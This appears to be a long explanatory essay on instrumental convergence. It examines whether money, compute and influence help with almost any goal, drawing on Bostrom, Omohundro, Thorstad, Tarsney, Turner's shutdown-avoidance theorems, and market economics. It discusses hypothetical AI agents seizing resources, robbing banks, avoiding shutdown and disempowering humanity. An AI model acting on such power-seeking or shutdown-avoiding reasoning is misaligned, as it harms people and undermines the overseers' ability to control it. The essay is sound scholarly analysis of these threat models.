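# Are money, compute and influence useful for almost any goal?

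## The claim that money, compute and influence help with almost any goal

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals will want many of the same things as means to those goals. For example, an artificial agent that wants to prove theorems needs computers to search for proofs, and perhaps paid mathematicians to check them. One that wants to make paperclips needs steel wire and machines to bend it. The two agents need mostly different things, but both have reason to begin by raising money, because money can buy all of them. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave an extreme example. He speculated that a machine trying to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers.

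Writers on AI risk care about the claim because, if it is true, they can predict something about a machine without knowing its goal.

### Goals, means and fungibility

A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it wants because it helps with something else. A miser wants money for its own sake, while the theorem prover wants it to buy computing time. An agent can pursue an instrumental goal without any separate desire for it. *Instrumental convergence*, an article on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), illustrates this with air travel. Nearly everyone on an aeroplane has a ticket, but that doesn't mean passengers enjoy buying tickets. The article adds that a paperclip maker with a separate desire for resources would probably make fewer paperclips, because it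 would be tempted to hoard resources.

A *generic means* is a resource that supposedly helps with almost any goal. The usual examples are money, compute (processing power, in practice chips and the electricity to run them) and influence (the ability to change what other people and institutions do).

People often explain the usefulness of money by calling it *fungible*, a word with two senses. In the narrow sense, a thing is fungible if one unit is as good as another, as one dollar is as good as any other dollar. In the broad sense, a thing is fungible if its holder can turn it into almost anything else. Every dollar on a bookshop gift card is worth the same as every other, but the card buys only what the bookshop sells. Compute falls between money and the gift card. An hour on one chip is about as good as an hour on an identical chip, but it produces only calculation. The theorem prover can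 use that directly, while the paperclip maker has to use the chip for planning or rent it out.

The claim that money, compute and influence help with almost any goal requires the broad sense, which comes in degrees and depends on where the holder is. Banknotes, for example, are worth very little on an uninhabited island. So it helps to consider the *conversion rate*, which is how much of something else, or how much progress on a goal, a unit of the resource yields.

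### From Hobbes to Bostrom

The idea is much older than computers. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes defined a person's power as his present means to obtain "some future apparent good". The good is "apparent" because it is whatever the person takes to be good, so the definition fits a monk as well as a merchant. Hobbes distinguished natural powers, such as strength, prudence and eloquence, from instrumental powers, such as riches, reputation and friends, which are means to acquire more power. He compared the growth of power to the motion of a heavy body, which moves faster the further it goes.

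Hobbes also wrote that people keep seeking more power because they cannot secure the means they already have without acquiring more, and not always because they hope for greater pleasure or cannot be content with moderate power. He thought this was why even kings, who have the most power, try to secure it through laws at home and wars abroad. This reason depends on rivals, so it would not apply to someone whom nobody could rob or conquer.

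Three centuries later, the philosopher John Rawls gave a similar role in his theory of justice to "primary goods", things that a rational person wants whatever else he wants. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) applied the idea to machines in *The Basic AI Drives*, which begins with a robot built to play chess. Without special precautions, he argued, the robot would try to acquire resources with no regard for anyone's safety, even though nobody had programmed it to. He called such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

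Omohundro's list of useful resources changed a little from one presentation to the next. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference presentation, lists space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work). In his *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the chess robot also wants computing power to run its algorithms and money for chess books and tutors, so it breaks into computers and robs banks.

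The case for money is rather different from the case for matter, though, because it rests partly on facts about an economy. Any computation takes time, matter and energy, even where there is no society. Money is useful only where somebody accepts it and has something useful to sell, and an agent could find itself somewhere that isn't true.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the claim its name and standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He wrote that some instrumental values would make an agent more likely to succeed under many final goals and in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His candidates were self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology, and acquiring resources.

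Bostrom argued that extra resources would be useful even to a *singleton*, an agent so far ahead that no rival can oppose it, which is a case Hobbes's reason does not cover. He thought such an agent would not stop at a modest level of wealth. With mature technology it could turn matter and energy into almost anything its goal called for, including more computers to think faster and for longer, backup systems, and defences. An agent that cared only about its home planet could still use the rest of the cosmos to work out better arrangements for that planet and to guard it. Even an agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could use extra resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32, provided that gathering them did not require it to give up anything it cared about and that no other action had a higher expected benefit.

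Bostrom's other limits on the thesis are just as important, though people who repeat it tend to leave them out. An agent that has no easy way to acquire resources, or to turn raw resources into useful infrastructure, may often find that gathering more is not worth the effort. The same may be true of an agent whose rivals are similarly powerful and have already secured everything within reach. An agent that cannot rule out powerful rivals also faces strategic questions that, Bostrom admitted, nobody yet fully understands and that may qualify the thesis in important ways. He also warned that knowing an agent's convergent reasons does not make its particular actions easy to predict.

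Bostrom's argument for unlimited acquisition applies to an agent that has no rivals and can settle other solar systems by launching a single self-copying probe. It doesn't show that a software agent that opens an online shop to raise funds, and so pays market prices and competes for customers, would also seek unlimited resources. The behaviour of rich people is also weak evidence about what such an agent would do. Bostrom observed that much human accumulation aims at status, mates, friends and influence, and an agent with no interest in these would lack that motive.

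Bostrom paired the instrumental convergence thesis with the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Instrumental convergence matters to the orthogonality thesis because defenders suppose that gathering resources takes the same skill whatever the goal, so an agent devoted to making paperclips could become as rich and capable as one devoted to human welfare.

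### Four steps from a resource to a goal

Money helps an agent with its goal only if the agent gathers the money, keeps it, and converts it into something needed for the goal, and the result then advances the goal.

Gathering money, compute or influence takes time and effort that the agent could have spent on the goal itself. It also requires an opportunity, such as a customer, a lender or an unguarded vault.

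Hobbes worried about holding on to resources once one has them. If an AI agent's money is in an account under its operator's name, the agent keeps it only as long as the operator allows. Protecting resources also uses some of them up. Omohundro predicts that self-protective systems would harden themselves physically, store data redundantly and spread it over several locations, all of which takes resources.

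The value of a resource depends on the uses available for it, as Bostrom remarks about technology, and this applies when an agent converts money into what its goal requires. A theorem prover needs someone to sell it computing time, and a paperclip maker needs someone to sell it wire.

The last step is easy to overlook because the earlier ones feel like progress. Suppose the theorem prover has no new ideas, and more searching with its old methods turns up nothing. It can then have plenty of money, security and chips and still be no closer to a proof.

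Some invented numbers show how the steps combine. Say the theorem prover can prove 10 lemmas (small results on the way to bigger ones) in a week of direct work. It could instead spend the week on a job that pays $1,000, with an 80% chance of getting paid, and expect to keep 90% of the pay after fees and losses. A chip-hour costs $2, and a lemma takes 50 chip-hours. The expected yield of the job is then

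1,000 × 0.8 × 0.9 ÷ 2 ÷ 50 = 7.2 lemmas,

and the agent does better to skip the job and prove things. If the price of a chip-hour falls to $1, the yield doubles to 14.4 lemmas and the job wins. If the operator freezes the account, the yield is zero, however good the other numbers look. (The sum treats every chip-hour as equally productive, which is a simplification.)

The money would help in every case except the frozen account, but in the first case the agent still shouldn't pursue it. Arbital's article makes the same point with a plane ticket. For someone who wants to get to San Francisco, paying $20,000 for a seat is better than staying home, but another seller charges $400. To show that a strategy is convergent, one has to show that no alternative does better for most goals.

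Vague strategies pass this test more easily than specific ones. It is hard to think of a plan that acquires no resources and beats every plan that acquires some, but it is easy to beat "acquire resources by mining them with pickaxes". Raising money falls somewhere between the two, and an example in Arbital's article counts against it. An unopposed superintelligence that wanted paperclips might get far more of them by ignoring property rights than by trading with people, and in that case trade is not a convergent strategy. On this reasoning, money is mainly useful to agents that are unable or unwilling to take what they want. That includes every agent anyone has dealt with so far, but it makes money less universally useful than matter or energy.

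Arbital's article offers a rough definition of "almost any goal". It represents each goal as a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome, and writes each rule as a computer program. The definition covers all such programs between 20 and 1,000 bits long, except those that no realistic computer could use to choose a plan. A type of strategy counts as convergent if the best plan that can be found is of that type for at least 90% of the remaining programs, an admittedly arbitrary threshold.

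Any such definition has exceptions. An agent with a bounded task and a built-in penalty for affecting the world would probably gather only the minimum it needs. Someone who treasures a particular oak will not cut it down for timber, even if the timber would help with most of the other goals she might have had. The oak example shows the weakness of counting goals. A count describes the space of possible agents, but nobody builds an agent by drawing a short program at random. The article acknowledges this limit, presenting convergence as a default that designers would have to work to avoid and making no prediction about what laboratories will build.

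### Helping with a goal and being pursued for it

Even if all four steps hold for an agent, it might not pursue the resource. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) separates two claims that Bostrom joins with the word "implying". The first, Goal Realization, is that some things would make an agent's final goal more likely to be realized, for a wide range of goals and situations. The second, Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.

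Thorstad's example is that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Goal Realization is about one goal at a time, while Goal Pursuit is about whole agents, and an agent with several goals may refuse to serve one at the expense of the rest.

Omohundro's chess robot does rob banks, because it has a single goal and nothing in that goal counts against theft. Thorstad has many goals, and some of them do count against it. Neither has made a mistake in logic, and Omohundro would probably accept the bank example, since he said from the start that designers can counteract the drives and later recommended building cooperative goals into machines. They disagree about whether advanced AI systems will be more like the robot or more like a person with scruples.

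Thorstad's evidence on that question is suggestive at best. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system that, told to cure cancer as fast as possible, gives every human tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would do this, and it refused and gave moral reasons. The exchange shows that a system given one crude goal can recognize reasons not to pursue it by any means necessary. But a chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is much weaker evidence of how an agent with real tools and a long task would behave.

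Thorstad adds that even Goal Pursuit doesn't specify how much power agents would pursue. Arguments that AI could permanently disempower humanity require what he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that agents would pursue enough power to cause this if they succeeded. He finds neither the informal arguments nor the best-known theorems about power-seeking strong enough to establish it.

For ordinary amounts of money, Thorstad's example weakens Bostrom's thesis less than it first appears to. Thorstad will not rob the bank, but he says he very much hopes to be paid every month. His scruples rule out one way of getting money, but he still wants it, and the same could be true of an AI agent with decent values and a theorem to prove. The split mainly undermines claims about how much money an agent will pursue and what it will do to other people to get it, because the usefulness of money does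 not determine either.

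## What must hold for more resources to help every possible goal

Money helps the theorem prover and the paperclip maker, but two examples don't show that it is useful for almost any goal. A claim about every goal requires a way to describe goals without referring to what they aim at. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, provides one, and several philosophers and computer scientists have used it to work out when a resource helps every agent and when it helps only some.

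### Goals as numbers, power as reachable lotteries

The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, starts with a finite list of at least three possible outcomes. An agent moves through a decision tree, in which some branches depend on its choices and others on chance, until it reaches one of these outcomes. A strategy therefore gives the agent a *lottery*, which is a probability for each outcome, such as 50% for A, 30% for B and 20% for C.

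A utility function with values from 0 to 1 represents the agent's final goals. The agent chooses the strategy with the highest *expected utility*, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Tarsney admits that this is a substantial assumption, but it concerns only how the agent pursues its goals, which can be anything.

To represent ignorance about an agent's goals, Tarsney imagines that its utility function is drawn at random. He assumes only that the draw favours no outcome over any other, rules out no utility function, and has zero probability of producing an agent that likes every outcome equally, which would in effect have no goals.

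In this framework, an agent's power is the range of lotteries it can bring about. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) similarly formalizes power as "the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals". We can find out what a sum of money does for an agent by comparing the lotteries it can reach with and without the money.

Tarsney's Proposition 1 covers *inclusion*, where one position offers every lottery that another offers and at least one more. A random agent is then more likely to choose the larger set than the smaller, though not certain to. No agent does worse with the larger set, because its best lottery from the smaller set is still available, and some agents do strictly better. An agent can randomize between strategies, so the smaller set has no dents or holes, and a flat plane can separate it from any lottery outside it. The direction of that plane corresponds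 to a utility function that ranks the extra lottery above everything in the smaller set. Slightly different utility functions would rank it the same way, so a random agent has a positive chance of having one of them.

Proposition 2 covers *interiority*, where the larger set extends past the smaller one in every direction. A random agent then chooses the larger set with probability 1. The larger set has room on all sides of the agent's favourite lottery in the smaller set, so the agent can improve on that lottery by shifting a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more, whichever outcomes those are.

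### Cash and a gift card

Suppose an agent without resources has a 1/3 chance of each of three outcomes, A, B and C. It then finds a gift card that it can spend to raise the probability of either A or B to 0.6, with the remaining 0.4 split equally between the other two outcomes. The card can't raise the probability of C.

The card raises the chance of success from 1/3 to 0.6 for an agent that wants only A. An agent that wants only C gains nothing. Any use of the card would cut the chance of C to 0.2, so the agent doesn't use it.

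Now replace the card with cash, which can raise any one of the three outcomes to 0.6. Spending it on an outcome adds 4/15 to the probability of that outcome and takes 2/15 from each of the others, so the gain in expected utility is

4/15 × (utility of the chosen outcome − average utility of the other two).

Unless an agent is indifferent among all three outcomes, its favourite is better than the average of the other two, so cash helps it. This is a small example of Proposition 2. The lotteries the agent can reach with cash form a triangle with the original three-way split in the middle. The lotteries it can reach with the card also form a triangle, but the original split is at a corner, so only Proposition 1 applies.

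The card still helps many agents. If each utility is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, five in six agents gain from it. The rest are agents for which C is the only outcome of above-average value. Someone who tested the card on a few agents could easily conclude that it was useful for any goal.

Cash and card move probabilities by the same amount and differ only in fungibility, but "helps every agent" follows only for cash. Applying Proposition 2 to real money requires the further premise that, for any outcome, some way of spending money makes it more likely. Tarsney suggests that an agent could expand its options in every direction by acquiring money, energy or compute. But he calls this connection "a bit more tenuous" than the one he draws for survival or information, because the assumption that generic resources help with any end involves "quite a bit of idealization".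 The theorem shows what follows from perfect fungibility. Whether money is anywhere near perfectly fungible depends on shops, laws and what particular goals require, which no theorem about lotteries can settle.

The example also assumes that an agent can hold the resource, and ignore it, without any drawbacks. The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, doubts that this is always true of extra options. Considering more options takes longer, and other people may resent or compete with whoever has them. He adds that defining power as an ability to pursue one's ends without drawbacks makes it trivially true that power is useful. Birthday candles without drawbacks would be useful in that sense too, but nobody predicts that superintelligent machines will stockpile them.

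Tarsney answers that a simple result about an idealized case can still be informative. Economists and philosophers learn something from the theorem that free information never hurts a rational agent, even though information is almost never free. I think this answer is fair as far as it goes. More importantly for money, he also concedes that most real choices, perhaps all, close off some possibilities while opening others, so real options are rarely related in the way either proposition requires.

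<br>

Even when a resource helps everyone, its value depends on the goal. Suppose an agent can try to get the cash, but a failed attempt leaves it with C for certain. An agent that values A at 1 and everything else at 0 will accept any risk of failure below 4/9, or about 44%. An agent that values A at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0 will accept a risk of only up to about 19%, because it already expects a good outcome without the cash.

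### No single scale of power

Tarsney's Proposition 5 shows that we can't compare power on one scale, as we do fortunes, when we don't know the agents' goals. Any complete ranking of positions will put some pair in an order that a random agent's choices need not follow.

The proof needs only one awkward pair. With three outcomes, the pair consists of the cash from the example above and a veto, which lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other two with probability 1/2 each. The table gives the highest expected utility each agent can get, counting an outcome it wants as 1 and any other as 0.

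| What the agent wants | Nothing to spend | Gift card | Cash | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Only C | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Anything but C | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Agents that are hard to please prefer cash, because they need to make one rare outcome likely, while agents that are easy to please prefer the veto, because they need only avoid one bad outcome. Tarsney's conditions allow a draw that almost always produces hard-to-please agents, but also one that almost always produces easy-to-please agents. So we can't say whether cash or the veto confers more power without knowing something about the agents.

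Tarsney can still compare some resources that buy different things. Suppose one gift card covers A or B and another covers only C. Neither card's set of lotteries contains the other's, but if we swap the names of A and C, the first card offers everything the second does. A random agent is therefore at least as likely to choose the first card as the second. This result assumes that the random draw of agents treats all outcomes alike, and an agent that wants C is still better off with the second card.

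### Stripping regions and keeping options

Earlier theorems make more specific assumptions about the world. In Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares's model, as Tarsney describes it, the world consists of separate regions. At each step the agent allocates resources among the regions, and the allocation determines how each region changes and which resources the agent can allocate next.

Suppose such an agent cares about some regions and is indifferent to the rest. It has a reason to strip a region it is indifferent to, and none to spare it, if it can recover more resources than the stripping uses and can use the surplus where it does care. The argument needs all of these conditions. Stripping a region may use more resources than it yields, or the region's contents may be useless elsewhere, as in the gift card problem. And an agent with even a mild preference about a region has something to lose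 by stripping it.

How often agents are indifferent depends on where their goals come from. An agent with an independent random preference about every detail of the world would almost never be indifferent to a whole region. But a goal that someone writes down, such as making as many paperclips as possible, leaves out nearly all of those details.

Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, proved theorems about keeping options open. They used a Markov decision process, a standard model in machine learning in which an agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. As Thorstad sets out their definition, the power of a state *s* is

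((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)].

Here V\*(s) is the maximum total discounted reward an agent could collect starting from *s*, and R(s) is the reward in *s* itself. The definition subtracts R(s) because power concerns what the agent can still bring about. E is an average over the reward functions the agent might have, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

Turner and colleagues define "most goals" by taking any set of beliefs about the agent's rewards and shuffling the rewards among the states. One state has at least as much power as another for most goals if it has more power under at least as many shuffles as the other does. They prove that this holds if the state's possible futures include a relabelled copy of the other state's futures. They also prove that moving towards the larger set of futures tends to be the best choice, provided the agent can't reach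 either set by some other route.

Their example is an agent that can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down for good. The right room has two states, and the agent can stay in either or move between them. The left room is the same except that the agent can't stay in one of its states. Shutdown is a single state. Most reward functions therefore favour the right room over the left, and either room over shutdown.

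Money fits the theorem if a rich agent can do everything a poor one can and more. But Turner and colleagues did not prove that agents gather resources. They conjectured that agents that care nearly as much about the far future as about the present would tend to do so, to the detriment of others, and Thorstad complains that they gave no extended argument for this.

He has three objections to what they did prove. One is that a theorem about avoiding shutdown doesn't show that an agent wants to disempower anybody. An agent that puts itself in the best position to save the whales counts as seeking power under this definition.

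Another concerns Dreamland, his name for a large network of harmless states that replaces the shutdown state. The states might be different ways of counting sheep, all connected to one another and with no way out. Dreamland contains a copy of everything the rooms offer, so by the same theorem most reward functions favour going there. Perhaps agents really would go, which would give designers an easy way to make them safe. Or a clever agent might notice that all the sheep-counting states are much alike, which would make counting options a poor guide to behaviour.

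Dreamland is a problem for the claim about money as well. Much of what money can buy is minor variation, and an agent that wants a proof gains nothing from forty more shades of paint. Having more options helps an agent only if they differ in ways it cares about.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that shuffled goals tell us little about an actual agent. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, most ways of shuffling these values among the four acts rank a crime highest, but he is no more likely to commit one. This is persuasive about Thorstad, because his values came from his upbringing and not from a shuffle. But as with the bank, his scruples don't make money any less useful to him.

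### Random desires and the missing purchase

Gallow asks whether an agent with random desires is likely to *pursue* resources. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and randomly samples how much she likes each possible world. The average is the same for every world, her liking is as likely to be above that average by a given amount as below it by the same amount, and how much she likes one world is independent of how much she likes any other. He proves that, for any two acts, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second, because the difference between their expected utilities is a weighted sum of random deviations from the average, which is as likely to be positive as negative.

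This result doesn't contradict Proposition 2, because the two describe outcomes differently. In the cash example, A is the same outcome whether or not the agent took the cash first. Gallow prefers "grand worlds", which also record the agent's choices, so that Sia can care about how she reached A. Reaching A with the cash and reaching it without the cash are then different outcomes. No lottery available to Sia with the cash is available without it, so inclusion and interiority both fail.

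In a version of the example that follows Gallow's assumptions, Sia has six independent preferences, one for each of A, B and C with the cash and one for each without, all drawn from the same normal distribution (the bell curve). Taking the cash and spending it on A is then exactly as likely to be better than refusing the cash as to be worse, as Gallow's result requires. But Sia has three ways to spend the cash, and only one has to be better than refusing, so Sia takes it about 66% of the time. In the original version, the cash helped every agent.

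Gallow accepts that Sia leans towards choices that leave her more choices later. He also finds that she leans towards acts that leave less to chance and towards keeping her present desires. But he denies that these tendencies amount to a bias towards resources or survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and faces the same choice again each time she survives. If her desires are chosen at random, she will often prefer roulette, because it can lead to further choices. Improving her technology may leave more to chance. And if her only goal is to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources would only delay her.

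Some of Gallow's critics reply that he never gave Sia anything like an act of acquisition, meaning a move that makes her later moves more effective. Suppose a list of 1,000 numbers describes the world, and Sia has a million moves. A small edit changes one number by 0.01. She can also spend a move on better technology, after which each edit changes a number by 0.1. By Gallow's theorem, Sia is equally likely to prefer a particular sequence of a million small edits or a particular sequence of one technological improvement followed by 999,999 larger edits. Yet for nearly all desires, the *best* sequence may still begin with the improvement, and instrumental convergence concerns what the best sequences have in common, not how two particular sequences compare.

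The reply is right about the logic, but whether it succeeds depends on Sia's desires. If she has an independent preference about every complete history, including the order of the edits, and the same number of moves available at every step, then equally many histories begin with each first move, so the improvement has no advantage. But suppose she cares only about the final list of numbers and likes similar lists about equally well. Small edits then keep her close to where she started, while amplified edits reach ten times as far, and there is probably a list in that range that she likes much more. Responding to an example of this kind, Gallow said he didn't know what random desires would favour, since plans that begin by acquiring power are more numerous but also less predictable.

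Recognizable goals are much more like the second case. A paperclip maker doesn't care in what order it bends the wire. Gallow's sampling is a reasonable way to represent knowing nothing about an agent, and he has shown that very little follows under it. But the claim that money helps with almost any goal was always more plausible for goals about the state of the world, where it doesn't matter which route to a result the money is spent on.

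### More resources than what?

The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, thinks there is an earlier problem with the idea that resources "promote" a goal. The obvious definition is that an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved, but this doesn't specify what that likelihood should be compared with.

Sharadin illustrates the difficulty with the example of Artie, who wants tenure. His chance is 95% if he publishes regularly, 75% if he publishes sporadically and 0.1% if he never publishes. He will probably publish regularly, so his overall chance beforehand is about 91%. If promoting a goal means raising its probability above what it was before, then publishing sporadically works against Artie's goal, which seems absurd when the alternative might be publishing nothing. Sharadin's solution is to define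 promotion relative to an alternative. Publishing sporadically promotes tenure compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly.

The claim that extreme wealth promotes almost any goal is then incomplete, because it doesn't state the alternative. Extreme wealth does promote almost any goal compared with having nothing, as Sharadin agrees, but few agents face that choice, and a basic income for every agent, human or artificial, would make it rarer still. The comparison that should worry people is with moderate wealth, and there he thinks the claim is false for many goals. If he wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner store right now, a million dollars makes success no more likely than one dollar does. Someone whose goal is to be middle class would do worse with the million.

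Bostrom's example of an agent with 32 paperclips suggests a reply, since the agent could always use a few more resources to check that it had succeeded. With enough ingenuity, Sharadin could probably also use the million to make getting the gum a fraction of a percent more certain. But almost any drawback of getting the money, including the few minutes' delay, would outweigh a gain that small. Sharadin's comparison therefore still lets moderate resources look useful for nearly every goal, but we can't simply infer that unlimited resources are too. As in the earlier example, money can work like cash for the first few dollars and like a gift card after that, still improving the chances of some outcomes but not others.

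### Near-absolute power

According to Tarsney, most of these complications shrink when an agent has *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for an agent that maximizes expected utility, because such an agent can choose its favourite outcome. Nobody is likely to have absolute power, but small changes in the available lotteries change expected utility only slightly, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive.

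In the choice between cash and a veto, suppose the cash could raise the probability of any one outcome to 0.98 instead of 0.6, leaving 0.01 for each of the others. An agent that wants only A now has a 0.98 chance of success with the cash and 0.5 with the veto. An agent that wants anything but C has a 0.99 chance with the cash and a chance of 1 with the veto. This second agent still prefers the veto, but the difference has fallen from 0.2 to 0.01. Easy-to-please and hard-to-please agents disagree less about the value of power when more of it is available.

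Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, unless they already expect to do very well without it or seeking it would require very large sacrifices. His model leaves out the possibility that an agent dislikes power for its own sake. He does not argue that the goals of real AI systems will resemble random draws, and he allows that training could give them predictable values that disincline them to seek power.

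Power in his sense need not come at anyone's expense, either. He imagines friends ordering a pizza, all willing to accept whatever toppings any one of them proposes. Each friend then has absolute power over the pizza. They become rivals once they want different toppings and stop giving way.

Tarsney expects the convergence results to reveal relatively little about behaviour in a world where many agents want different things and none can hope to dominate. Seeking power in such a world is risky, and it can rule out things an agent may want, such as a quiet private life. A software agent that runs an online shop is in this position. A good month's sales will slightly raise the probability of some outcomes, and which ones depends on what other people are willing to sell it.

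## Markets: how money turns into compute and other goods

The agent can spend the shop's takings on anything other people are selling, at the prices they ask, which is why money is fungible in the broad sense.

Without money, the theorem prover would have to barter. If it translated manuals, for example, it would have to find someone who owned idle chips and also needed a manual translated. With money, it can sell the translation to one person and buy chip-hours from another. What it can buy then depends on what people are selling, how much they charge, and whether they are willing to deal with it. All of these can change while its bank balance stays the same.

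If markets are good enough, an old theorem in economics implies that owners with quite different aims should make exactly the same investments. The theorem doesn't depend on counting goals or drawing them at random. It is probably the best argument that nearly every kind of agent has reason to make money, though it relies on strong assumptions about markets.

### Fisher's separation theorem

The theorem comes from the American economist Irving Fisher, whose best-known account of it is *The Theory of Interest* (1930). Smith (1996), in *Fisher Separation and Project Valuation in Partially Complete Markets*, restates it for an investor who can invest in productive projects, borrow and lend. The investor can make its decision in two steps. It first picks the projects with the greatest *present value*, the sum that would grow into a project's future income at the market rate of interest. It then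 borrows or lends to have the money when it wants it.

Suppose a project costs 100 today and returns 130 next year, and the interest rate is 10%. The present value of the return is 130 ÷ 1.1, or about 118, so anyone who takes the project turns 100 into something worth about 118 today.

Suppose two owners each have 100, which they can invest in a project that returns 130 next year or lend at 10% interest. One is impatient and wants to spend as much as possible today. It invests its 100, borrows about 118 against the return, spends that, and repays the lender with the whole 130 next year. Without the project, it could have spent only 100. The other owner is patient and wants as much as possible next year. It invests its 100 and gets 130, whereas lending would have brought it only 110. Both owners take the project, even though they want to spend the money at different times.

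They also agree on what to refuse. A project that cost 100 and returned 105 would have a present value of about 95, and neither owner would want it. If a project can grow, they agree on its size as well. The rule, in HET Website's *Irving Fisher's Theory of Investment*, is to keep investing until the last unit earns just the rate of interest. If *f*(*I*) is next year's output from investing *I*, and *r* is the interest rate, the right amount satisfies

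*f* ′(*I*) = 1 + *r*.

So if a second 100 returned 115 and a third returned 105, both owners would invest 200 and stop.

Owners with different tastes agree on how to invest because they have access to a loan market. Without one, an owner would have to trade spending today directly against output next year, and its choice would depend on its tastes. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that an owner who can borrow and lend does better by ignoring its tastes while it invests and considering them only afterwards. In a passage from his 1970 textbook, reprinted by the economics website Econlib, he says that "attained wealth" alone should govern the productive decision.

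The calculation did not depend on why either owner wanted money. The impatient owner could be the theorem prover, who needs chip-hours today, and the patient one could be the paperclip maker, who is saving up for wire. With good enough markets, both should run the same shop the same way. As Smith observes, investors with different preferences can even leave the project to a manager who knows nothing about what they want.

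The theorem does not address whether owners hoard money. The impatient owner makes as much as the patient one but has nothing left a year later. The theorem also describes a project only as sums of money on certain dates, so it does not apply to an owner who cares how the money is made. Thorstad's bank robbery, for example, would have an excellent present value.

### When the markets are worse

Each of Fisher's assumptions about markets can fail, and the same project shows what happens to the agreement when one does.

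If nobody will lend to the impatient owner, it must choose between 100 today and 130 next year, and if it is impatient enough it will take the 100. A high interest rate on loans has the same effect. At 35%, the most it could borrow against the project is about 96, less than the 100 it started with. The patient owner still takes the project, so the best investment now depends on what the owner wants. Borrowing limits could matter a great deal to an AI agent acting for itself. A bank might reasonably hesitate to lend to a borrower that cannot sign a contract in its own name and whose operator could delete it before the loan fell due.

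Transaction costs cause a similar problem. If arranging the loan cost 20 in legal fees, the impatient owner would have 98 to spend and would be better off without the project. The patient owner would pay no fee because they need no loan.

Uncertainty makes the problem harder because owners with different goals can prefer different investments. Suppose the project returns either 260 or nothing, with equal chances, so the average is still 130. One owner needs 110 next year to reach its goal and has no use for more. It can get the 110 for certain by lending its 100, so it refuses the project. Another owner needs 250, which it can't get by lending, so it accepts the project for an even chance of reaching its goal.

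The cautious and ambitious owners would agree again if someone would buy the risk. Suppose investors will pay 118 today for the project's uncertain return. The cautious owner can then take the project, sell the return, lend the 118 and have 130 next year for certain. The ambitious owner can take the project and keep the return. Economists call markets *complete* when every risk has a price like this, and in that case Fisher's result still holds under uncertainty.

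Real markets cover some risks and leave out others. In Smith's example, a farmer trying a new seed can fix the price of the crop in advance with a forward contract, but has no such contract for how well the seed will grow. An oil company can protect itself against a fall in the oil price more easily than against a disappointing well. Hirshleifer thought that "in the real world markets will necessarily be incomplete", because there are too many possible states of the world and running a market costs something. Smith recovers part of the separation between production plans and owners' preferences. For owners with a particular mathematical form of risk aversion, the best production plan doesn't depend on how patient they are, though it still depends on their attitude to risk and their beliefs about the risks they cannot trade.

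Some assets are useful for only one purpose, which makes them poor security for a loan. If the project's 100 goes into a machine that bends wire into a shape nobody else wants, the lender could never resell the machine for much, and the owner is stuck with it if the owner's plans change. An agent that converts its savings into specialized equipment can therefore use them for far fewer purposes than if it had kept the cash. Fisher avoided this problem of leftover machines by assuming that production uses up all capital, an assumption that Friedrich Hayek later criticized, according to the HET Website.

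The last assumption is that the investor is too small to move prices. Suppose chip-hours cost $1, and the project uses so many chips that it pushes the price up to $1.30. If the theorem prover lends its $100, it can buy 110 chip-hours next year. If it invests in the project instead, it gets $130, which buys only 100. The paperclip maker spends its money on wire, so it is better off with the $130. The two owners disagree about the project, although both are patient and neither faces any risk.

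A big buyer also gets less for each dollar, because its own purchases raise the price. If the price of a chip-hour is $1 plus a cent for every hour bought, 100 hours cost $2 each and 200 hours cost $3 each. The total rises from $200 to $600, so the buyer spends three times as much for twice as many chip-hours.

Fisher's model has only one good, income, so nobody in it has trouble finding a seller. Real buyers of compute do have trouble finding one, even when they are among the world's richest companies.

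### Memory chips and electricity

AI chips need fast memory, and three companies make nearly all of the advanced kind: Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States. In October 2026, SK Hynix predicted that the memory shortage would last through 2030. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) also reports the company's record quarterly revenue of $78.3 billion. SK Hynix profits from the shortage and so has a motive to exaggerate it, but memory buyers are acting as though they believe the prediction. *AI Ate the Memory Market* (Faisal, 2026) relays *Wall Street Journal* reporting that Micron has presold at least $150 billion of memory, and describes buyers who sign five-year contracts and pay billions upfront to keep their place in the queue.

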